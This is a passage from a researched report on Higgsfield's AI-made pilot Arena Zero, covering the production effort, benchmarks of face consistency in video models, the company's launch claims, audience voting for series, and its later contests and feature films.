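Firmer numbers are available for *Hell Grind*. Screen Daily reported that its first 25 minutes took 16,181 video generations for 253 finished shots, or 64 per shot. The average shot lasted about six seconds. At the same rate, *Arena Zero* would have needed about 6,400 video generations, not counting stills. That is well above 5,000, though still consistent with "more than 5,000". If the actual number was closer to 5,000, the pilot may have had simpler shots, or its makers may have been less selective.

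The *Hell Grind* figures aren't fully consistent either. Keeping three or four cuts from every 20 generations means only five to seven generations per cut. The directors may have been describing a first selection, most of which was dropped in the edit.

Higgsfield has not disclosed how long the pilot took to make. Soul Cinema had its public preview in early March, and Gadgetbyte Nepal's review is dated 26 March, about two weeks before the official announcement. If the team used the public version, it had roughly three weeks before the review. But a team inside the company could have had the model much earlier, so production may have taken longer.

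Higgsfield has not published the cost either, an omission criticized in the same review. At Mashrabov's estimate of $500 per minute of AI-made commercial video, ten minutes would cost $5,000. Gadgetbyte Nepal mentions user reviews that put a video of under a minute at $300 to $400, which gives a similar total. But these are prices for ordinary users, and neither estimate shows the cost of four people's working time.

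### Keeping a face the same across many shots

A changed face is a common reason to reject a clip. *EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways researchers have tried to prevent this. Some systems make a consistent set of stills and then animate each one, much as Higgsfield's manuals recommend. Others generate every shot in a single run, so the network can compare a face across shots while it is still forming them. Others work through the script in order and use earlier shots to guide the next.

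Animating stills guarantees consistency only between the opening frames of shots, as *Mise-en-Video* (2026) points out. If a woman faces the camera in the still and then turns her head, the model has to generate her profile, which may look different in the next shot. *VideoMemory* (2026), which uses this method on sequences of 4, 8 and 12 shots, therefore measures consistency in the middle frame of each shot, after the picture has had time to drift. Generating all the shots in one run avoids the problem but takes a great deal of computation. HoloCine, a well-known research system that works this way, makes videos of about a minute.

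*StoryMem* (2025) instead saves selected frames from finished shots and gives them to the model as a memory when it generates later ones. In the researchers' comparison, the systems that animated stills failed to keep faces, clothes and even the look of a street consistent, while HoloCine's picture quality suffered. *StoryMem* did better on both consistency and picture quality. But a saved frame contains everything in the scene, so the model may have trouble separating a character from the room or from other people. A mistake in one shot can also be saved and repeated in the next.

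He and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, tried to fix this with a system called EntityMem. Before making any video, it generates several portraits of each character on a plain background and picks the best. A separate check rejects faulty portraits. For each shot, the software gives the video model only the portraits of the characters in that shot, along with a rough layout of where they stand. This is close to an automatic version of the reference sheets that Higgsfield's directors prepare by hand.

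To test it, the researchers adapted 140 scripts from existing films and shows, with a total of 2,491 shots and up to 50 in one episode. An AI model scored how well each character matched the written description, on a scale from 0 to 1. EntityMem scored 0.740, compared with 0.452 for StoryMem and 0.349 for HoloCine. It also put the required characters on screen 96.7% of the time, compared with 84.9% for StoryMem. These results are good evidence that separate portraits help, at least with the open research models tested.

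The results for consistency between shots are less impressive. The judge accepted a character as the same person in 40.6% of cases with EntityMem and 22.6% with StoryMem. A character who did not match the description counted as a failure, so a system could not score well by repeating the same wrong face. Where both systems had drawn the characters well enough to compare, they scored about the same, which suggests that EntityMem's advantage comes mostly from matching the description. EntityMem did slightly worse than StoryMem on objects.

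He et al. found that character consistency in existing systems falls sharply as the number of shots between a character's appearances grows. Their hardest scripts include gaps of more than 30 shots, which would last more than two minutes in a film with four-second shots.

Commercial models have difficulty keeping a character's face consistent between shots. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems, including several that Higgsfield has offered, on scripts that specify the timing, camera and content of every shot. To check faces, software finds the same character in each shot, converts the face into numbers describing its features, and measures how close those numbers are across shots. On a scale of 0 to 100, Seedance 2.0 scored 78.3 in the main test. MiniMax H3 came next among the newer models with 65.3, followed by Kling 3.0 with 58.6, and Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro with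 57.9 each.

The gap between Seedance and Kling is large enough that knowing which one animated *Arena Zero* would help a good deal in judging how hard the team had to work. But the scores do not translate directly to a real production, because the models in the test worked only from text, while a film-maker would add reference pictures and discard the failures. The test videos were also only 4 to 15 seconds long, with fewer than three shots per script on average, and a face has many more chances to change in a film with 150 shots.

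*MSBench* also shows that models often fail to follow instructions about the camera. Seedance 2.0 scored highest for following the requested angle, framing and movement, with only 58.1 out of 100. Kling 3.0 reliably made the requested number of cuts but used the right kind of transition, such as a fade, only about 40% of the time. Transitions are a smaller problem for a film like *Arena Zero* because an editor can add a fade in seconds but can do very little about a shot from the wrong angle except generate it again.

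Groups also remain difficult. *GroundShot* (2026) shows this with a six-shot scene of three people talking in a living room, including an older woman in a powder-blue jacket. Competing systems changed people's faces, showed the wrong number of people or lost track of the jacket. *GroundShot*'s own system made none of these errors, but its makers chose the example. The errors match Mashrabov's complaint about scenes with several characters.

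The story of *Arena Zero* suits these limits fairly well. In Higgsfield's description, one character is pulled into an unknown world and fights a series of opponents. The lead has to look the same for ten minutes, but an opponent in a single fight has to do so for only perhaps a dozen shots, and a duel puts just two people in the frame.

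## What the launch promised and what it delivered

*Arena Zero* had been online for at least two weeks when Higgsfield announced its debut. In a press release of 10 April 2026, Higgsfield said it was opening its streaming page, Higgsfield Original Series, with the pilot. Gadgetbyte Nepal had reviewed the film on 26 March and compared the page's design to Netflix's.

The first known mention of the launch is *Higgsfield just dropped Original Series*, a user's post on the freelancer website Contra that was online by 23 March. The user presented the Original Series page as Higgsfield's next step after its Action Contest, a competition for AI-made films, and already knew that audiences would vote on which shows to continue. Higgsfield's press release of 18 March, *The Largest AI Film Competition Highlights Emerging Trends in Global AI Filmmaking* (2026), reported nearly 8,800 entries to the contest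 and $500,000 in prizes.

Higgsfield must also have been advertising face licensing by late March, because Gadgetbyte Nepal's reviewer doubted that people could license their faces yet and suspected the offer was a ploy to bring more visitors to the site. The April release therefore gave the press a new reason to cover offers that were already public. Higgsfield tied the release to the company's first anniversary, but the company was more than a year old. Its web product had turned one on 31 March.

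Gadgetbyte Nepal criticised Higgsfield's March marketing for suggesting that the ten-minute film had saved $100 million, a claim absent from the April release. A two-hour film with a budget of $200 million costs about $1.7 million a minute, so ten minutes of it would cost about $17 million. Higgsfield could get close to $100 million only by comparing its pilot with an entire blockbuster.

### One episode and a list of trailers

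Higgsfield summarizes the plot in one sentence. VO3 AI, a rival company, gives a fuller summary in *5 Steps to Create Your Own Arena Zero AI Short Film*, a blog post promoting its own video tool. According to the post, a broke gamer is accidentally carried off to an intergalactic arena and must fight for Earth's survival. Most of the film takes place in the arena.

Gadgetbyte Nepal's reviewer reported that the film reminded some viewers of *Video Game High School*, a web series about a school for competitive gamers. It also reminded the reviewer of *Thor: Ragnarok*, in which Thor has to fight as a gladiator on an alien planet. The film resembles these works only in its premise. Higgsfield advertised opponents from "other fictional universes", but neither the reviewer nor VO3 AI identified a character taken from another work, so the opponents may all be Higgsfield's own inventions.

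VO3 AI is a weak source for anything beyond the plot. Its post claims that *Arena Zero* built an audience by releasing episode after episode while viewers voted on what came next, but Higgsfield had launched with a single episode. It also claims, without a source, that four people made the film in four days. To run 5,000 generations in that time, each person would have had to start more than 300 a day, or about one every two minutes over a ten-hour day. That may be possible for still images, which the software can produce in batches, but it would leave little time to choose among them or edit the film.

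The rest of the opening catalogue consisted of trailers. In the April release, Higgsfield named nine: *Bucket List*, *Buddy*, *Dinoforce*, *Misfortune*, *Mother Trucker*, *Spit & Glow*, *Tails of Steel*, *Vermin Control Unit* and *Viking Courier*. In an undated post on its blog, Higgsfield gave two other totals, "twelve trailers" and "ten pilots".

The ten pilots are probably *Arena Zero* plus the nine named teasers. Higgsfield also referred to ten series films when answering a question from GamesBeat. The twelve trailers are harder to explain. GamesBeat pictured *Zephyr* and described it as one of Higgsfield's "cinema concepts". It is not among the nine and could be one of the missing titles. Higgsfield may also have counted a trailer for *Arena Zero*, or added and removed titles between March and April.

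It is a stretch to call all ten of them pilots. A trailer can't show whether the characters and story hold up over a whole episode. This matters more than usual for AI-generated video, because a few striking shots avoid the problem of keeping characters consistent. Higgsfield presented the lack of full episodes as an advantage, arguing in its release that the vote would reduce the risk of choosing a series by building an audience "before a single full episode is produced". That would save Higgsfield money, but apart from *Arena Zero*, voters would be choosing between trailers for shows that had not been made.

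### "Crowdsourced"

The headline of the April release was "Higgsfield Launches Industry-First Crowdsourced AI TV Pilot Where Influencers Become AI Film Stars". Crowdsourced work comes from a large, open group of people, but Higgsfield's own creative team and an experienced director, Zholdaskali, made *Arena Zero*.

The release describes Zholdaskali as "SXSW and Rotterdam-selected" and names the film *Auru*. The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind* gives the festival film's title as *Sicko*. These are almost certainly the same film, since *auru* is Kazakh for "illness". The credential is therefore sound, although the SXSW selection was at the newer London festival rather than the better-known one in Texas.

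Further down in the release, Higgsfield used "crowdsourced" to describe how it would choose which series to fund. Audiences would watch the entries and vote, and Higgsfield would develop the winners. The word fairly describes this plan for later series, but the headline applied it to a pilot that the company had already made without the public's help.

The trailers were probably in-house work too. Higgsfield's blog attributes their launch to "the Higgsfield team" and describes outside film-makers as joining later. The company was inconsistent about how they would join. In the release, it promised that the platform would "soon" let anyone submit and pitch a pilot. On the blog, it told creators to enter its contests, whose best entries would earn a place on the page. Both routes could coexist, but only the contests existed at the time.

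### "Influencers become AI film stars"

No influencer or other licensed person is known to appear in *Arena Zero*. Higgsfield named none in the release, on its blog or in the answers GamesBeat published, though the headline gave it good reason to. Since the film used AI voices and no motion capture, an influencer could have contributed only a face. The hero seems to be a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that is not a replica of any identifiable person. Higgsfield may have based the face on someone without saying so, but that would not make an unnamed, unrecognised person a film star.

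The headline refers instead to a scheme Higgsfield was introducing that would let influencers license their likenesses to AI productions for a fee. The company said it was "already receiving inbound offers from prominent influencers" and planned to work with them on "upcoming projects", but it didn't name any or claim to have signed one. GamesBeat reported that creators were encouraged to license the likeness of anyone willing, and that Higgsfield might later develop the idea into a marketplace.

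The company's reasoning explains why it put influencers in the headline. In conventional film-making, a producer hires an actor partly for the performance. If software supplies the performance, a real person is still valuable for a familiar face and a following. Higgsfield argued in the release that casting could then reflect "visual recognizability, reach and cultural relevance", and it told GamesBeat that even influencers with little charisma on camera could have a likeness act for them. *Arena Zero* could not test this argument, because it had no familiar face to draw an audience. The release gives no viewing figure for the film. It cites more than 4 billion views for all the AI content "across the Higgsfield channels".

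Licensed faces appeared later. The PR Net's *Higgsfield AI Premieres "The Cully Hill Boys"* describes a 110-minute film released in August, with AI versions of the fighter Israel Adesanya and others, as the first fully AI-generated feature to star licensed likenesses. That claim covers only features, so it does not rule out a licensed face in a ten-minute pilot, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

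### "Industry-first"

The headline literally means the first crowdsourced AI pilot, but *Arena Zero* was not crowdsourced. On its blog, Higgsfield made the broader claim that Original Series was "the first complete AI streaming platform" for full episodes made from scratch with generative AI. At least two AI-made series had begun before it.

One was *On This Day... 1776*, made by *Time* magazine and Primordial Soup, the director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio. According to Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026), the first two episodes came out at the end of January 2026, about two months before *Arena Zero*. The series was to run for a year, with short episodes about what happened on a given day of the American Revolution 250 years earlier. Its makers used various AI tools to create photorealistic scenes with George Washington,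 Thomas Paine and Benjamin Franklin. The voice actors were human, so Higgsfield could argue that its pilot, with AI voices, was more fully AI-generated, but the headline didn't include that qualification.

A British company, AiMation Studios, is a more direct counterexample because it had both a series and a service to show it on. Forbes reported that the first episode would appear on 8 December 2025, on YouTube and AiMation's own video-on-demand app, with new episodes weekly. The series depicted a contest to the death, which Forbes likened to *The Hunger Games* set in *Westworld*. A team of five gave each AI character hundreds of pages of backstory, let the characters' actions in a simulation determine the story, and edited the episodes from the simulation's logs. "We did not pick who died and when," Tom Paton, who ran the project, told Forbes. Higgsfield, by contrast, planned to let viewers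 decide which stories continued.

Higgsfield's claim depends a good deal on the word "complete". According to the blog, film-makers could now generate a film with Higgsfield's tools and release it on Higgsfield's page, and so had "a complete ecosystem in one place". This is a narrower claim than being the first AI streaming service, and neither AiMation's app nor *Time*'s series disproves it. But Showrunner, a service from the San Francisco company Fable, had already combined generation and release. It launched in July 2025 and let people generate episodes of animated shows from written prompts and share them. Higgsfield could still claim a first for photorealistic video, or for selling so many video models next to its own shows, but each added condition makes the achievement smaller. Its page also had too little on it to be called complete, since a visitor could watch every full episode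 in ten minutes.

Claims to be first are common in this business. Forbes credits Paton with the world's first AI feature film, and Higgsfield would soon claim firsts for its own features. Rivals soon had series too. By August, Artlist, which also sells tools to video-makers, had a service for AI-made and partly AI-made productions, Artlist TV. Artlist's *The Arc Premiere in London* describes *The Arc*, the service's most-watched series, as a continuing show with regular new episodes.

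Higgsfield went beyond claiming a first, declaring on its blog that the question of whether AI could produce real cinematic work "has already been answered" by *Arena Zero*. Only weeks earlier, critics had reached a different conclusion about *On This Day... 1776*. Ars Technica collected their verdicts: The AV Club complained of repetitive camera movements and "waxen characters", CNET called the videos "AI slop", and The Guardian found them "ugly as sin".

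Gadgetbyte Nepal was kinder to *Arena Zero*, and thought that people who rarely watch films could not tell whether AI or ordinary animation software had produced it. This compares the pilot with computer animation, not filmed actors, so the praise is milder than it sounds. Most viewers know what Washington looked like and how people move in a room but have nothing to compare an alien gladiator with, so a good fantasy fight is weak evidence that the same tools could handle a historical drama.

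### Funding or support

GamesBeat's article follows the April release closely, often word for word, but differs on what the winners of the vote would receive. Higgsfield promised winning concepts "support and promotion" for full-scale production, while GamesBeat wrote "funding and promotion". Funding would commit Higgsfield to paying for at least part of a series, whereas support could mean much less, such as free credits, technical help or a prominent place on the website.

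GamesBeat probably worked from a different version of the text. Its article includes two sentences from Zholdaskali that are missing from the release, including a remark that AI "removes intermediaries between an idea and its execution". If GamesBeat had an earlier draft, Higgsfield may have weakened the promise before publishing, but the word could also have come from the company's answers to GamesBeat's questions.

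On its blog, Higgsfield offered the best contest entries "sponsored production", which is closer to funding. None of the three texts specifies a budget, a number of episodes, a deadline or who would own a winning series.

Higgsfield later made the page less prominent on its site. According to Higgsfield's *What's new*, the company opened a Community page for users' work in mid-October, with "Originals" as one of its tabs. On 15 October the home page menu still had a separate link to the series. By 2 December Higgsfield had removed that link, and the menu advertised a new Short Drama tool and a talent contest with $1 million in prizes. The Community page was still in the menu, so visitors may have been able to reach the series from there.

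## Contests and audience votes as a way to choose series

Higgsfield announced in April that viewers would vote on which of its shows became full series and, later, on ideas from outsiders. It would distribute the winners on its streaming page and on social media. GamesBeat called this "a crowdsourced greenlighting model". At a studio or broadcaster, a few executives usually greenlight a film or series, meaning they decide to pay for making it.

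### A vote without rules or results

The announcement directed readers to the Original Series page to vote, so voting had probably begun by 10 April. Higgsfield published no rules for the vote, so it is unclear whether voters needed a paid subscription, whether they could vote more than once, or how many votes a show needed to win. Higgsfield also gave no closing date, so the vote could run indefinitely without producing a winner. Higgsfield never said whether it would be bound by the result.

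By December 2026 Higgsfield had published no vote totals and named no winning series. There is no sign of a second episode of *Arena Zero*, or of an outside film-maker's pilot going to a vote. Zholdaskali later made *Hell Grind*, which was not among the teasers Higgsfield had named in April. The company may have received too few votes to act on, or decided that feature films were a better use of its directors' time.

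The reception of *Arena Zero* gives little idea of how a vote on it would have gone. Higgsfield has released no viewing figure for the film, only a total for all its channels, and VO3 AI's praise was advertising for its own tool. The only independent review on record, by Gadgetbyte Nepal, was mostly favourable and praised the "engaging storyline", but one review can't show whether viewers would have returned for a second episode. *Hell Grind* later drew far more press attention.

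### Would a vote reduce the risk?

A series is risky because the producer spends most of the money before anyone knows whether people will watch. Higgsfield argued that its vote "de-risks greenlighting". That could be true if the vote picked shows people would later watch, or if it built an audience in advance.

People who vote on a website choose to do so, and they may differ a good deal from the audience a series needs. If 100,000 people see the teasers for two shows, 10,000 might want to watch show A and 20,000 show B. But if A's fans belong to an online community and 20% of them vote, while only 2% of B's fans do, A wins by 2,000 votes to 400, even though B would have had twice the audience. A larger vote doesn't correct the error. If a million people saw the teasers and the same proportions held, A would win by 20,000 to 4,000.

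Higgsfield's own visitors probably also judged teasers differently from ordinary viewers. Many of its customers make videos for a living, and they may admire a teaser for a difficult camera movement or a face that stays the same from shot to shot, things that ordinary viewers take for granted.

Liking a teaser is also weak evidence that someone will watch a series. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 concepts would hold an audience for a full season. If a strong concept has a 60% chance of getting a popular teaser and a weak one has a 30% chance, 12 strong concepts and 24 weak ones would get popular teasers. Choosing a concept with a popular teaser would raise the chance of success from one in five to one in three, so most choices would still fail. The odds could be worse for AI-generated shows, since a teaser can hide poor character consistency.

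Creators can also cheat in an open vote by registering many accounts or paying someone else to do it. Higgsfield had already blamed fake accounts for the trouble with its Black Friday sale. A creator with a large following can get much the same result honestly by asking fans to vote, and the count then measures the size of the following.

The case for a vote is weaker when a series is made with AI. An hour of conventional drama can cost millions of dollars, so a producer has good reason to look for evidence of an audience first. If ten minutes of AI video costs roughly the $5,000 that Mashrabov's estimate implies, plus a small team's wages, Higgsfield could make second episodes of two or three shows and count how many viewers return, since a series depends on people coming back.

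The hope of building an audience early is more reasonable. People who voted for a show may feel some stake in it, and a company can tell them when it is released. But the show has to come out fairly soon, and people who voted for the teasers in April were still waiting eight months later.

### Amazon's public pilots

Amazon had tried a similar approach on a much larger scale. Amazon Studios, its film and television arm, began in 2010 by inviting anyone to upload a script. In April 2013 it put 14 pilots online for free. Viewers rated the episodes and answered survey questions, and Amazon then ordered five series, including the political comedy *Alpha House*. It did not publish the detailed results, and it treated them as one of several factors in its decision.

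The method produced some excellent television. *Transparent*, from the 2014 pilots, won the Golden Globe for best comedy series, and *The Marvelous Mrs. Maisel*, from 2017, won the Emmy for outstanding comedy series. *Bosch* and *The Man in the High Castle* also began as public pilots and ran for years. But Amazon cancelled *Betas*, one of its first five choices, after one season, and ordered *The After* in 2014 but abandoned it before making a second episode. It's hard to say how much credit the viewers deserve for the successes, because Amazon's executives had chosen the writers and paid for the pilots before anyone voted.

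Amazon's rejected 2013 pilot *Zombieland* shows how self-selected voters can matter. It was a television version of a popular film, with new actors in the main roles, and many of the film's fans disliked it. When Amazon turned it down, its co-writer Rhett Reese complained that the fans had "hated it out of existence". Amazon may have had other reasons, but the people most likely to rate the pilot were those most attached to the original cast. A series could perhaps have found a different audience.

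Amazon ended the public pilots in 2018, under its new studio head, Jennifer Salke. It had ordered none of the three comedies in the last batch, but the main reason was probably competition. Netflix was ordering whole seasons without a pilot, so sought-after writers had little reason to audition in public. The pilots also caused delays. Viewers who liked *The Man in the High Castle* in January 2015 had to wait until November for the rest of the season. By then Amazon was already making exceptions for famous names such as Woody Allen, and it later moved towards very expensive productions such as its *Lord of the Rings* series, for which a pilot would have made little sense.

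Amazon closed its open script submissions in the same year. They had led to at least one series, the children's show *Gortimer Gibbon's Life on Normal Street*, by the preschool teacher David Anaxagoras. That is a small result for more than seven years of submissions, but it shows that an open call can find someone the industry would have missed.

Amazon's viewers judged complete episodes with the intended cast, while Higgsfield's voters had one complete episode and a set of teasers.

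### Angel Studios' paying members

Angel Studios, a Utah company known for Christian and family films, lets paying members watch submissions and vote on which ones it should release. Some submissions are short samples of an idea, and others are finished films. The membership program, called the Angel Guild, charges a monthly fee and had more than a million members by 2025.

Angel's great success is *Sound of Freedom*, a thriller about child trafficking that took in about $250 million worldwide in 2023. The film had been finished for years but had no distributor, so Guild members saw something studio executives had missed. But their approval doesn't guarantee a wider audience. *Cabrini*, a film about a Catholic missionary that Angel released the following year, took in only about $20 million against a reported budget of $50 million.

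Angel's voters are as self-selected as any, but this matters less because they also pay to watch the films. They share broadly similar tastes and often bring other people to the cinema. Some of the income from *Sound of Freedom* came from supporters who bought tickets for strangers. Higgsfield's subscribers, by contrast, pay for video-making tools. Their votes may predict what other AI film-makers admire, but there is less reason to think they predict what the public would pay to watch.

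Companies that hold a vote and then don't follow the result can expect complaints. The magazine Documentary reported on a contest by Decentralized Pictures, a nonprofit that says it is democratizing the film industry and bases its awards partly on users' scores. The two winning projects, which received $100,000 each, had placed 7th and 26th in the vote. "Why even have a contest if you're going to disregard the votes?" asked Brian Tessier, the producer of another entry. Online votes can easily go wrong, so the nonprofit had a defensible reason to look beyond the scores, but entrants who had campaigned for votes felt misled. Higgsfield risked the same reaction by telling viewers that they would decide.

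### The Action Contest

Contests were the way in for outside film-makers, as Higgsfield's blog had told them. The Action Contest, which ended shortly before *Arena Zero* appeared, asked for an action scene that would make people wish the film was real. It offered $500,000 in prizes and drew 8,752 entries from 139 countries. A jury chose the winners.

Higgsfield gave first prize, $150,000, to *GRANDMA vs WASP*, by Muhannad Nassar in Detroit and Simon Meyer in Germany, who had never met in person. Nikolay Shestak, an actor and film-maker, won $100,000 for *CUPID*. The brothers Ash and Aram Gevorkyan won $50,000 for *SCRATCH*, which they made in five days, and 20 others received $10,000 each. Ash Gevorkyan said that many people had taken *SCRATCH* for a trailer and asked for a link to the full film. His account is the best evidence in Higgsfield's favour that a short AI video can create demand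 for something longer, but it comes from a prizewinner and does not show how many of those people would have watched a whole film.

The jurors came mostly from AI video, visual effects and advertising, and some were close to Higgsfield. On the company's contest results page, *Make Your Action Scene*, a juror named Yelaman from the visual-effects studio Buralqy compared an entry to "another one of our cool release videos". The remark suggests that Buralqy also worked on Higgsfield's promotional videos.

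Higgsfield promised a "comprehensive snapshot" of AI film-makers but released little beyond the entrants' countries. The last column of the table shows each country's entries divided by its approximate population.

| Country | Entries | Share of all entries | Entries per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,805 | 20.6% | 1.2 |
| United States | 1,041 | 11.9% | 3.0 |
| Germany | 278 | 3.2% | 3.3 |
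| France | 230 | 2.6% | 3.4 |
| Italy | 228 | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Brazil | 212 | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 196 | 2.2% | 2.8 |
| 132 other countries | 4,762 | 54.4% | – |

Advanced Television's *AI film contest data points to industry living alongside Hollywood* (2026) argued that these figures challenge the industry's assumptions, since fears about lost jobs centre on Los Angeles while the entries pointed to cities such as Mumbai and São Paulo. The spread is impressive, with more than half the entries coming from outside the seven leading countries. But India leads mainly because of its large population, and the United States sent more than twice as many entries per person. The figures also count films entered for a prize and do not measure paid work in Los Angeles or the other cities.

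According to Higgsfield, the top winners planned to make films, not series. Shestak meant to put the prize money into an independent superhero film. Another winner, whom Higgsfield did not name, was spending the prize on Higgsfield's platform to make a feature. Higgsfield said a "major Hollywood figure", also unnamed, was involved. Higgsfield had offered the best contest entries sponsored production and a place on the Original Series page, but by December it had not announced a series by any of the winners.

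### The Global Film Festival

On 10 August, Higgsfield opened a much larger contest, the Higgsfield Global Film Festival, with $1 million in cash prizes. First prize was $500,000, second was $200,000 and third was $100,000. An audience award was worth $100,000, and ten honourable mentions received $10,000 each.

The jury was also far better known. It included Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar and former president of Walt Disney Animation Studios, and Higgsfield advertised three other jurors by their films: the cinematographer of *Ford v Ferrari* and the directors of *Resident Evil* and *I, Robot*. According to *Pixar Co-Founder Ed Catmull Joins Jury For GenAI Film Competition* (Lang, 2026), Higgsfield billed Catmull as "the man who invented 3D graphics". This is an exaggeration, since others were making 3D computer images in the 1960s, but Catmull was a pioneer. Creative Bloq noted that in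 1972 he made a digital model of his left hand, which later appeared in the film *Futureworld*. It also reported that his appointment, soon after layoffs at Disney, had revived the argument over AI in animation.

Early criticism also concerned the terms of entry. Higgsfield at first required entrants to be subscribers but had dropped that condition by the time the contest opened, as ContentGrip's *Higgsfield’s US$1M film festival turns creators into its next growth channel* explains. Anyone aged 18 or over with a free account could enter where the law allowed it, but only paying subscribers could vote.

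Entrants had to generate all their AI images and video on Higgsfield. After the deadline, the company made every eligible project public, including its prompts, discarded generations and other files. This let staff and the public check whether entrants had made their films as claimed, and it gave the company thousands of worked examples of its product. Entrants kept their copyright but granted Higgsfield a permanent, free licence to use their films in advertising, whether or not they won. ContentGrip therefore saw the festival as a way of winning customers. The terms support that reading, since they could give Higgsfield a large library of advertisements for a million dollars, a modest price if enough of the films are good.

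Some of the festival's other conditions make it an odd place to look for a series. Higgsfield's (2026) official rules, last updated on 16 September, required each entry to be a standalone film of at least three minutes, which put a first episode with an unresolved story at a disadvantage. All sound had to be AI-generated, so entrants could not use even a song they had written and recorded themselves. The rules also banned the face or voice of any real person, including the entrant, so the influencers whom Higgsfield had promised to turn into film stars could not appear. The listed prizes were cash, with no commitment to develop a winning film into a series.

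#### How the festival vote worked

The festival rules are the best guide to how Higgsfield runs an audience vote. Until 12 September, entrants could publish unfinished films, and subscribers could cast one vote on each, up or down, and change it later. Higgsfield ranked the films by an undisclosed formula based on votes, followers and comments, and reserved up to 50 places on the shortlist for the leaders. According to Higgsfield's *Global Film Festival*, a page for entrants, Higgsfield staff could add their own choices to the shortlist but could not take any of those places. Subscribers then voted on the finished shortlist for the audience award, and the jury chose the other 13 winners.

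The rules banned bots, fake accounts and bought votes, and entrants could not vote for their own films. But entrants with a subscription could apparently vote against rivals' films, and Higgsfield kept those negative votes secret. Requiring voters to have a paid subscription made cheating more expensive but still possible. At $25 a month, the price Higgsfield advertised in its Black Friday sale, a thousand extra votes would cost $25,000, a quarter of the audience prize. Higgsfield could discard suspicious votes, but outsiders could not check its decisions because it published only the ranking, not the scores.

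In another Higgsfield contest, for films made with Seedance 2, engagement on Higgsfield's own platform counted for 15% of each score and engagement on social media for another 15%. The Global Film Festival required entrants to post their films publicly, but the jury was to ignore how well the posts did.

#### Entries and finalists

An early guide from Higgsfield set a deadline of 3 September and promised "a fixed schedule that doesn't bend for anyone", but the company later extended the deadline to 16 September. Tóth (2026) reported 67,223 entries from 176 countries in *67 ezer nevezésből jutott döntőbe egy magyar AI-film egy nemzetközi filmfesztiválon*, an article on the Hungarian news site Index. That was almost eight times as many entries as the Action Contest had drawn. One person could enter any number of films, so there were probably fewer film-makers than entries.

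Higgsfield said its staff would review every entry, and the rules allowed 22 days for this. If every film ran the minimum three minutes, watching them all once would take about 3,360 hours, or 19 people working full days for 22 days straight. Higgsfield could have managed that, but it may also have used software to reject incomplete entries, or stopped watching the weaker films early.

Tóth reported that 126 films reached the final, about one in 530 entries. One was *ROAR*, by the Hungarian film-maker Donát Sisák. If the finalists were the whole shortlist, the community's 50 places made up at most 40% of it, and Higgsfield's staff chose at least 76 of the films. Under the rules, the winners were due to be announced at the end of October, but the latest reported result is this list of finalists from mid-October.

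## From a ten-minute pilot to feature films, May to August 2026

The vote produced no series, but the people who made *Arena Zero* went on to make longer films. Zholdaskali directed *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy that Higgsfield showed in Cannes in May, and co-directed *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute crime comedy that came out in August. Higgsfield also made a 15-minute animated film, *Kök Börü*, which relied much more on manual work.

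*Zephyr*, which GamesBeat had pictured in April, came between the pilot and the features. According to a Higgsfield press release reproduced by the Philippine Herald, members of the *Hell Grind* team had earlier worked on both *Zephyr* and *Arena Zero*. Higgsfield's web page *The most advanced AI video model* lists a *Zephyr: Special* among projects whose prompts and assets anyone can open. *Zephyr* seems to have drawn little press attention, and it probably mattered most as practice for the team.

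### A series episode that grew into a feature

*Hell Grind* follows four street thieves, Roco, Lulu, Jax and Rein. During a heist, Roco accidentally activates an ancient artifact that sends Lulu to the underworld. The others try to get her back, travelling through a Tibetan temple and feudal Japan. Zholdaskali wrote the script with Adilkhan Yerzhanov, whose film *The Gentle Indifference of the World* was in the official Cannes programme in 2018.

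*Hell Grind* began as a series. El.kz's *Director of "Auru" presents AI-generated horror film at Cannes* describes a first episode that grew into a feature. Video Highlight's *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*, a summary of Higgsfield's video diary of the production, shows the team starting on "Episode 2" less than a month before Cannes and aiming for an 80-minute film. The finished film ran 95 minutes, and a reviewer who saw it in Cannes noticed that it still divided into segments of about twenty minutes. *Hell Grind* is therefore the closest Higgsfield came to continuing a series past its first episode.

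Higgsfield said that 15 directors, cinematographers and editors made the film in 14 days for under $500,000, of which $400,000 went on computing. Most of them worked in Almaty. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the execution phase took about two weeks, but that the film-makers had developed the idea and script over several years. The press release calls the 14 days a "generation window", and the 25-minute first episode probably came before it.

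With those limits, the claim is believable. According to the diary, the team split the film into segments, each with its own director, and each group aimed to produce 2.5 usable minutes a day. At that rate, two groups would make 70 minutes in 14 days, enough to complete a 95-minute film that already had a 25-minute opening. The fair comparison is with the time a conventional film takes for shooting and visual effects, not the years it can take to get from script to premiere.

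### Shown in Cannes, but not by the festival

Higgsfield unveiled the trailer on 16 May at an industry event it hosted with the film company Goldfinch, and showed the whole film on 21 May at the Cinéma Olympia, a cinema in Cannes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the film was debuting at the Cannes Film Festival. Mashrabov wrote on LinkedIn that "we just premiered at Cannes" and called Cannes the room where new cinema "gets legitimized".

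The festival contradicted this. A spokesperson quoted in Landymore's *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong* confirmed that *Hell Grind* was not part of the official programme and said third parties had organised the event. Higgsfield replied that it had shown the film at the Marché du Film, which it called an "accredited component of the Cannes ecosystem".

The Marché is the festival's film market, where producers try to sell their work to distributors. A producer can buy a slot there, a festival representative told El.kz, whereas films in the official selection are chosen by the festival's programmers, who reject nearly everything they receive. JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026) explains that market screenings are usually by invitation, and that producers often say a film played "in Cannes" when they mean the town. Landymore notes that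 *Sharknado*, a film about a tornado full of sharks, also played at the market. Higgsfield's reply was accurate about the market's official status, but a paid screening is not evidence of what the festival thought of the film.

*Hell Grind* may not have been eligible for selection, because the main festival has banned films made wholly with AI, according to a *Variety* article quoted in the forum post *Hell Grind (2026)* (2026). Tribeca, a major festival in New York, accepted a different AI feature that spring, *Dreams of Violets*, for a premiere on 10 June, according to *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release from Fountain 0, the company behind the film. *Dreams of Violets* is a drama about the killing of protesters in Iran.

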